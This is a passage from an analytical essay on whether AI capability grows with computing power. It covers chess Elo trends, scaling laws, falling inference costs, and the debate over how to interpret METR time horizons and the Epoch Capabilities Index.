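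Grace defends a weaker claim, that humanlike AI is unusually likely to arrive around the time hardware matches the brain, though the date isn't certain. If the brain relied only on simple methods, humanlike AI would appear as soon as someone could afford enough computing. If it relied on methods that are very hard to discover, hardware would hardly matter. Grace thinks the truth is probably in between. She adds that if the hardware arrived and humanlike AI didn't, that would be evidence against the importance of hardware. By Moravec's estimate, this had already happened in 2015, when a brain's worth of computing cost $3 an hour and no machine could do a typical person's job. AI systems that write essays and pass bar exams followed within a decade. That is within the range of dates the various estimates give, but the range spans more than sixty years for budgets from $1,000 to $1 million,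 so the timing is only weak support for predicting AI from hardware.

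## How much capability extra computing buys

Premise 3 is that capability follows computing. In Moravec's strong version, AI performance improves at about the same pace as the hardware. A weaker version is only that more computing makes machines better, though perhaps by less with each increase. Chess is a good test because programs have had ratings since the 1980s.

### Computer chess

The Elo system rates players by their results against one another. A player's expected score in a game depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. If player A is rated d points above player B, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and 400 points gives 91%.

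In a January 2018 article for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Ed Felten plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line, by about 50 points a year for over thirty years. AI Impacts also found fairly steady progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of progress at the earlier pace.

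The hardware improved exponentially over the same period. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports how fast one version of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, runs on processors that cost less than $1,000. Stockfish examined about 1,000 positions a second on a 1989 processor and about 71 million on a 2021 processor, so its speed doubled every two years. Chess algorithms also improved rapidly. Felten concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in playing strength.

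Some readers objected that the straight line came from the choice of scale. Suppose we replace each Elo rating R with E = 10^(R/400). Player A's expected score against player B is then E_A/(E_A + E_B), so the new ratings predict every game exactly as well as the old ones. A gain of 50 Elo points a year multiplies E by 1.33 each year, so the same thirty years of progress look exponential on the new scale, with E doubling every 2.4 years.

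In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepted the mathematics and added that any measure can be converted the same way, since exponentiating a linear trend makes it exponential and taking the logarithm of an exponential trend makes it linear. He still considered Elo the natural measure of chess skill, because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. A reader replied that games only show who is better, so any numerical scale would be arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

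The strong version of Moravec's claim fails on either scale. Gaining 50 rating points a year for thirty years multiplies E by about 5,600, while computing that doubles every two years grows about 33,000-fold over the same period. Part of the rating gain also came from better algorithms rather than extra computing.

Felten also expected progress to level off soon on both scales, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program makes a suboptimal move 1% of the time and a game lasts 50 moves, so it errs about once every two games. Against a perfect opponent, it would score 50% in the games without errors and at worst lose the others. Its overall score would be at least 25%, which is no more than about 200 rating points below perfection. Felten used Ken Regan's research on the error rates of the best programs to put the ceiling near 3,600. Stockfish was then at about 3,400, and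 he thought AlphaZero, a new program from Google's DeepMind, might be around 3,500.

Computer Chess Index (2026) has since rated successive versions of Stockfish on a consistent scale:

| Version | Released | Rating in short games | Rating in long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 |
| 15 | April 2022 | 3461 | 3605 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 |

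In long games, the rating rose by about 75 points a year until April 2022 and by about 6 points a year after that. In short games, growth slowed less, from about 90 points a year to 24. One would expect this near a ceiling, since a program with less time makes more mistakes and has more room to improve.

The ratings do not confirm the figure of 3,600, because each list compares programs with one another and has its own scale. In Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, the top program has 4,101 points at Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The measured gain from an improvement also depends on test conditions. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18, but Computer Chess Index shows 31 in short games and 10 in long ones. The developers then reported up to 44 points more for Stockfish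 19, which has a better neural network. Some of the flattening may therefore occur because strong opponents have become very hard to beat, even while the program keeps finding better moves.

Linear progress was enough for chess programs to overtake people. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, although AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning a match does not prove a higher rating. Programs took the lead in ratings in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and the human record was Kasparov's 2851. The human record later rose by 31 points, to Magnus Carlsen's 2882 (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). Programs, improving by 50 points a year, gained that much in about seven months.

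*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) found that the best human players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when personal computers and the internet spread, and in the late 2010s, when chess programs based on deep neural networks arrived. Ratings may understate these gains because they compare players with others who are also improving. Even so, humans improved far too slowly to keep up with computers.

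### Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues tested whether the pattern in chess also holds elsewhere, using data on computing power and performance in chess, Go and three fields of practical importance: weather forecasting, protein folding prediction and oil exploration. They found that performance in all five rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same gain within a field, however much computing was already in use.

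| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Weather forecasting | Error in temperature forecasts | one third of a degree Fahrenheit less |
| Protein folding | Accuracy of predictions | 6.7 points |
| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's drilling | 43 percentage points |

If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the computing available on a constant budget grows tenfold every 5.6 years. Each tenfold increase would improve temperature forecasts by a third of a degree.

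Computing power statistically explains 49 to 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. It may not have caused that much of it, because methods and data also improved over the same years. The protein results come from only five data points, and the oil results come from a single company. The oil trend also can't continue for long, since a success rate that gains 43 percentage points at a time soon reaches 100%.

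In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses these results to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines would grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

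Thorstad thinks many readers will find that implausible. Anyone who accepts it has to explain what sort of intelligence grew so much, and why that growth should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design better machines. If intelligence instead grows linearly while computing grows exponentially, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially.

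Felten had made a similar argument from chess. If a machine improves itself at a speed proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, then after time T its intelligence is roughly proportional to T × log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. He found it very plausible that designing machines has such diminishing returns, but said nobody can know for sure.

Both arguments depend on the scale used. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies the exponentiated rating by four, so on that scale chess strength has grown exponentially, though more slowly than computing. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. The exponentiated rating is one candidate, but its defenders must still show that it measures intelligence better than Elo does. His argument against explosive growth does not weaken the simpler claim that machines will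 overtake humans, since the linear gains he cites in chess were enough to take machines past every human player.

### Scaling laws for language models

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and its loss is a penalty that grows as the probability it gave the correct one shrinks.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing, more data or larger models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general form of such a scaling law as:

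L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing, A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls. L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot fall below however much computing is used, because even a perfect model could not always predict a writer's next word. The formula is an empirical description of a range of experiments, so the exponent can differ from one setting to another.

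In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord worked out how much more computing the 2020 law requires to lower the loss. The exponent for computing was 0.05. If we ignore the floor, halving the loss requires k times as much computing, where k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^20, or about a million. Ten times the computing lowers the loss by only 11%, and a thousand times lowers it by 29%.

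If the budget stays constant and computing per dollar keeps growing at its current rate, halving the loss would take 34 years. It would take less than nine years if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently. Both estimates ignore the floor, the part of the loss that more computing cannot remove. If the floor accounts for half of the present loss, no amount of computing can halve the total.

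More computing also helps only if developers balance the size of the model against the amount of text it is trained on. A small model can't absorb a very large amount of text, and a large model learns little from a small amount, so model size and text have to grow together. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a revised law for balancing them, known as Chinchilla after their model. Ord notes that in their results the loss falls even more slowly than a power law would predict.

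A power law nevertheless gives better returns than the logarithmic pattern in chess. If computing grows fivefold a year, an exponent of 0.05 lowers the loss by about 8% every year, which is a slow exponential decline. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that scaling laws have this form, but answers that the returns are still far from proportional.

Ord found logarithmic returns in a later generation of models. In a chart OpenAI published in 2024, its o1 model's accuracy on difficult school mathematics problems rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing used. This held for both training and answering. Ord writes that in computer science, a method that needs exponentially more resources for steady gains usually resembles brute force, such as trying every possible solution.

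More recent research has examined reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers, using problems from mathematics alone or from mathematics and programming. Two curves fitted the results on five standard tests well. On one, each doubling of computing adds the same number of points forever, while the other is an S-curve that levels off. Because both curves fitted well within the range tested, the experiment could not establish which one holds at larger scales.

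*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings also follow power laws in the amount of computing used. It describes intrinsic performance, a measure that scores a system by the least training compute that could produce one equally good. By definition, an efficiently trained system's capability on this measure rises exactly as fast as its training compute. The measure doesn't show how much more useful the better system is.

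### The falling cost of a fixed result

Scaling laws describe how much more computing a better result takes. Once AI has achieved a result, the cost of matching it falls quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark scores with the prices that AI providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of each test by multiplying the amount of text the model read and produced by the price of that text, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Their main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

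| Test | Annual fall in the cost of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The paper summarises these results as costs falling five- to tenfold a year, so the cost halves every four to five months. The estimate for software rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs did not fall at all. Costs fell fastest for the highest scores. In science, they fell 31-fold a year for the best group of models but only 1.7-fold for the weakest.

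Prices can fall because hardware gets cheaper, because competition reduces profits, or because algorithmic progress allows the same result with fewer operations. For example, developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, or design a model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Algorithmic progress is specific to the task, while better hardware makes every calculation cheaper.

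To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.4 to hardware prices, which fell 30% a year, and the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithmic progress. Their estimate matches one from Epoch AI, cited by Ord, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for training about threefold a year.

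The factor of 3 depends on which models one counts. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, even those that performed worse than cheaper models already available, the estimate for science questions dropped to 0.85 (interval 0.4 to 1.7), which would mean that efficiency fell slightly each year. The factor of 3 therefore describes the improvement a careful buyer could get, and the average new model improved much less.

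At a threefold reduction each year, the number of operations needed for a given result halves in under eight months, while the number of operations that a dollar buys takes 1.7 years to double. Forecasts based on hardware alone, such as those comparing $1,000 computers with brains, leave out this faster trend. Forecasters can't simply add it, because the estimate describes how quickly the operations needed for a known result decrease, and it may not apply to abilities that no AI yet has.

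According to Forethought's essay, algorithmic progress lowers the constant in the scaling law but does not change the exponent. A developer with algorithms three times as efficient needs a third of the computing to reach any given loss, but halving that loss still takes a million times as much computing.

The best results can become more expensive while old ones become cheaper, because a slightly better score can require far more computing. If a unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper but the better score takes a hundred times as many units, the cost rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On science questions, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending per test. The share was much smaller in mathematics and software.

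In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in December 2024 running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he thought hiring a person to solve one of these puzzles would cost less than $5, and that his ten-year-old child could do it. AI can thus pass the human level on a test years before it becomes cheaper than a person, though if its cost falls five- to tenfold a year, a 600-fold gap closes in about three or four years.

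### How small reductions in error bring large gains

Loss and test scores are also poor guides to practical value. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, each increase would lower the loss by only 19%. Ord nonetheless calls both improvements very noticeable, and says that GPT-3 showed signs of grasping concepts that were beyond GPT-2.

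One reason is that errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes occur independently. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs. At 99.5% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Systems that notice and correct their own mistakes depend less on getting every step right.

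The human error rate sets another threshold. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considers a task such as recognising faces, where the human error rate stays fixed and the machine's falls exponentially. As long as people make fewer errors than the machine, they keep doing the task and the machine adds no value. Once the machine makes fewer errors, its value rises quickly, then levels off as its error rate approaches zero. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, a machine with error rate e improves on people with error rate h by (R − W) × (h − e) per decision. The gain reaches half its maximum when e falls to half of h.

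Felten used this model to argue against an explosion, because the gain on each task is limited. He acknowledged that doing one task better may also make other tasks easier. A reader added that machines and people make different mistakes, so checking the cases where they disagree can be valuable even before the machine is more accurate than people.

High costs may also be worth paying for a single success. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* agrees that logarithmic returns probably limit how widely people will use the most expensive models. But if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, the thousandfold increase in cost might be a bargain, because the problem has to be solved only once.

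## Whether AI capability can be said to grow exponentially

Felten and his readers agreed about the result of every chess game but disagreed about whether the programs had improved linearly or exponentially. The same question arises with the two best-known charts of general AI progress. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, finds that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially, while the leading systems improve along a nearly straight line on Epoch AI's index of test results.

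### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place may have finished a tenth of a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as going from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, money or working time, also has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another.

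Exponential growth works by multiplication, so it needs a ratio scale. If the temperature goes from 10 to 20 to 40 degrees Celsius, it seems to double twice. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 104, so the increases are 36% and 53%. The second increase is twice as large as the first on both scales, so an interval scale can still show that a change is speeding up. An ordinal scale can't show this, because any rescaling that keeps the order is equally valid, including the one that made Felten's straight line exponential.

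A test score is on a ratio scale as a count of right answers, but as a measure of ability it is usually at most ordinal. Someone who answers 60 out of 100 mathematics questions correctly is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers 40 correctly, but that doesn't make them 50% better, and a person who scores zero may still know some mathematics.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR tries to avoid this problem by measuring AI in human working time. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a probability of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert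 data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing stock trades so that it runs about thirty times faster takes eight hours.

METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average as they made more than 800 attempts at its tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times; for example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. For 21 of the original tasks it had no usable timings, so researchers estimated the length.

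Each AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50% whatever the value of β. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the AI completes a 15-minute task 80% of the time and a four-hour task 20% of the time, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

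A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a task hard for an AI is therefore unrelated to how long it takes a person.

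### Growth rates published in 2025 and 2026

The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again. The last column shows each doubling time as growth per year.

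| Tasks in the suite | AI systems released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 170 | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 170 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| 228 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 228 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 228 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Both suites show faster growth in recent years, but the rate depends on which tasks METR includes. On the new suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither system had changed. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper. The long tasks, which matter most for the newest systems, have the weakest timings. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

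Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 719 minutes, or almost 12 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also said that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The longest task takes a person about 30 hours, so the suite contains few tasks that the best systems fail.

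METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee (2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*) that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR lowered the estimate to 12 hours in March, when it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

Alexander Barry's note for METR shows that horizon estimates can behave strangely near the end of the task suite. Opus 4.6's horizon would have been nine hours instead of 12 if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though it would have performed better. Its failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry gets a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes when he uses only METR's private tasks. He also estimates that one person's time on a task often differs from the typical time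 by a factor of two or three.

### What METR has published since May 2026

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was still the last system on METR's chart as of October 2026. By August, METR had given no horizon for systems including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The chart therefore doesn't cover the much stronger systems released in the second half of the year.

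Longer tasks would extend the measure, but they are hard to make. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that most tasks of more than 16 hours are not self-contained, so maintaining the measure in its original form may eventually not be worthwhile. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes avoiding new human timings by inferring each task's difficulty from AI results and converting that into an estimated human time.

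The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure in dollars that METR introduced in July 2026. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. METR tested six systems on making a small language model train faster, a problem that volunteers had already worked on for two years. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the systems' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Dollars form a ratio scale, but six results on one problem do not yet show a trend.

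### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the company's index combines scores from 41 tests, or benchmarks, into one number for each AI. Few systems have taken all the tests, and newer systems have mostly taken harder ones. To compare two systems that have never taken the same test, the method therefore uses the results of a third system that has shared a test with each of them.

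Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. A program fits all three to the known scores. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Two tests can be equally difficult and still differ in α. On ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, a system's expected score rises from 25% to 72% when its capability rises from 140 to 150 points. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test of the same difficulty, the same gain in capability raises the expected score only from 39% to 59%.

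The index's zero and the size of its points are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a system that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. This in effect treats the index as an interval scale.

The formula also helps explain why the line looks straight. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(α(C − D)), so each point gained multiplies the odds on a given test by the same factor. On ARC-AGI, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about eight. If AI development multiplies the odds by a fixed factor every year, the index rises by a fixed number of points each year, just as a fixed ratio of winning odds corresponds to a fixed difference in Elo rating.

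The two charts are therefore compatible. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. The best scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which would be three doublings a year, or one every four months. That is close to METR's rate for systems released since 2023.

Some important claims hold only if the index does more than rank models. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR used Anthropic's own index, which also combines benchmarks. Growth on that index is measured in points per year, so the comparison describes capability only if a point is worth the same at 150 as at 130. METR warned that the index covers tasks that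 are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### Lewis's argument that the axis creates the exponential

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that neither chart can settle how AI capability grows. If one plots the share of METR's tasks that each AI completes, instead of the logarithm of its time horizon, the chart over time looks almost the same, because each gain of about six percentage points goes with one doubling of the horizon.

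The suite's design makes this unsurprising. Its tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings. If each doubling contains an equal share of the tasks, that share is about 6%, so an AI has to complete another 6% of the suite to double its horizon. The horizon then grows exponentially when the score rises steadily. The logarithm of the horizon also correlates well with Epoch's index, and Lewis concludes that the two charts show essentially the same thing on differently spaced axes.

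METR did not simply stipulate this relationship. It timed people independently, and AI systems might have found long tasks no harder than short ones. Lewis accepts that the fit is an empirical finding, but he thinks it reveals more about people than about AI. He proposes that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty:

time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

An adult who has memorised the times tables answers much faster than a child who has to work them out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Psychologists who study response times have similarly found that differences in ability multiply the time a task takes. When Kwa and colleagues at METR gave contractors problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, but few would call the maintainers 18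 times as capable.

On this model, an AI that handles tasks one step harder each year has a time horizon that grows tenfold annually, so linear progress in ability is enough to produce METR's exponential trend. The length of a task also depends on who does it, since a task that takes one group of professionals two hours may take another group four.

Lewis then considers treating the horizon literally as an amount of capability. Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added another 426. The step between these two versions, released less than three months apart, would then be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Defining capability as a multiple of the horizon, or adding a constant, would not change which gain is larger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would likewise be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

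The Opus example depends partly on noise. Barry's estimate from private tasks alone, 7 hours 11 minutes (431 minutes), is less than twice 293 minutes, and on 80% horizons Lewis finds that the gain was about 40% of everything before it. But any quantity that more than doubles gains more in that step than in its entire previous history. This is true of transistors on a chip, and nobody finds it absurd, because people agree on what one transistor is. The Opus example persuades only readers who already have some sense of how large an advance in AI was. Lewis relies on that sense openly, and points out that METR proposed the horizon as an intuitive measure.

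He finds Epoch's intervals no more secure, because they depend on the curve assumed to relate capability to score. This logistic curve has the same basic shape for every test, so a rise from 22 to 37% always counts as much as a rise from 88 to 95% on a test with the same slope. But in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, a straight line cut off at both ends explained the scores as well as the logistic curve did. The method also put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at roughly twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. The paper suggests that sparse data on older systems may explain this.

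### Whether progress really sped up in 2024

METR's measure and Epoch's index both show AI improving faster from 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's enlarged task suite, uses Epoch's index as a check on METR's results and notes that progress on the index also became about twice as fast early that year. Two measures that agree would normally be better evidence than one.

Lewis suspects that these measures of AI capability share a flaw. AI companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024, around when researchers published many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Those tests separate recent systems about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier tests do. METR's suite similarly shifts from very short tasks to longer ones, and scores began to rise faster once systems had passed that shift. If longer tasks magnify small differences in ability, steady progress would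 appear to accelerate there.

He calls his evidence far from conclusive. Epoch's formula allows for differences in sharpness, and the tests may have changed at the same time as AI really did start to improve faster. Even so, the two charts are weaker confirmation of each other than they appear.

### Replies based on odds and working time

METR's formula gives an AI's odds of completing a task as (h/t)^β, where h is the AI's time horizon, t is the task's length, and β sets how sharply the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is the same for every system, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by 2^β on tasks of any length, which puts the horizon on a ratio scale. Barry found that using one β for all systems predicted results on unseen tasks better than giving each system its own. To a good approximation, then, the odds of success on METR's tasks have grown exponentially, whether or not capability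 in general has.

Lewis accepts such scales for games, where being good is nearly the same as winning, but doubts that they carry over to other abilities. A system that beats another on a programming test at odds of 1,000 to 1 is not necessarily 1,000 times better at programming, because a tiny but consistent advantage can produce those odds.

A stronger reply is that working time is itself a meaningful measure. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), calls human time a common currency for very different tasks, and takes METR's clear trend as a sign that human time measures something real. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so completing tasks twice as long has an economic meaning even if "twice as intelligent" has none. On this reading, the amount of human work an AI can do in one assignment really is growing exponentially.

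Lewis grants that this interpretation is reasonable, but considers time horizons only loosely connected to economic value. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's experiments with programmers found effects of AI ranging from 20% slower work to 20% faster work. The tasks used to measure horizons are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although it improved at a similar rate on both.

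Records from inside AI companies make the gap look larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about their staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests. At Google, the equivalent task length was about nine minutes. Horizons extrapolated from capability indexes were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the difference, perhaps a factor of ten, could arise because METR times people who are new to a task, while company staff know their own projects.

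Naam also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The slower growth matters more to the argument than the gap, because forecasts are more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting level. The series covers only a few months, and staff may give AI more demanding work as it improves, so the data can't yet establish how fast AI is improving at real work.

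### Equal multiples that are not equally hard

METR assumes in its curve that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can rise more steeply in some places than in others. In their fuller model, each task also has its own difficulty, and related tasks tend to be similarly hard.

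The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by fitting them to some task families and predicting results on the others. Both models scored better than METR's approach on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, whose time horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Estimates for the strongest systems hardly changed.

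The critics do not dispute the exponential growth that METR observed, but they question its interpretation, because an equal multiple of human time does not always represent an equal gain in ability. Neither approach uses release dates to estimate a model's time horizon, so the regular growth over time is a finding, not an assumption.

Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score in log-odds, without converting it into human time. After a simple rescaling, these scores matched METR's line almost exactly, more closely than the horizons they had calculated themselves. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been estimating this ability all along. That supports part of Lewis's case, because the ability scores rise roughly linearly while the horizon grows exponentially on the same data.

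The time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty across METR's suite as a whole, but may not be elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to video understanding, where human time had little relation to AI success. In 2026, Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of work tasks. METR reports exponential trends in several other fields, with time horizons of very different lengths.

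### Forecasting without a scale of capability

Premise 3 requires less measurement than the language of exponential growth suggests. An ordinal comparison is enough to establish that a machine has overtaken people at a task. A forecaster estimating when this will happen needs a measure that follows a regular trend and a point on it that represents success. Plotting the same trend on a different scale doesn't change the predicted date. However, Kurzweil's description of scientists a thousand times as intelligent as today's requires a ratio scale of intelligence, which nobody has constructed.

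In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is 3.4 doublings from the 16-hour horizon of May 2026, so AI would reach it in early 2027 at one doubling every 89 days, or in early 2028 at one every 196 days. Both dates assume that difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate for tasks longer than any in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should. If difficulty rose faster or slower beyond 30 hours, the dates would shift even if AI kept improving at a constant rate.

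Choosing the point that represents human performance is also difficult. METR's human professionals succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. According to Lewis, their horizon was about an hour and a half when scored the same way as an AI's. Opus 4.6's horizon was eight times as long, but that does not mean it was eight times as good a programmer or could do a programmer's whole job.

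## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

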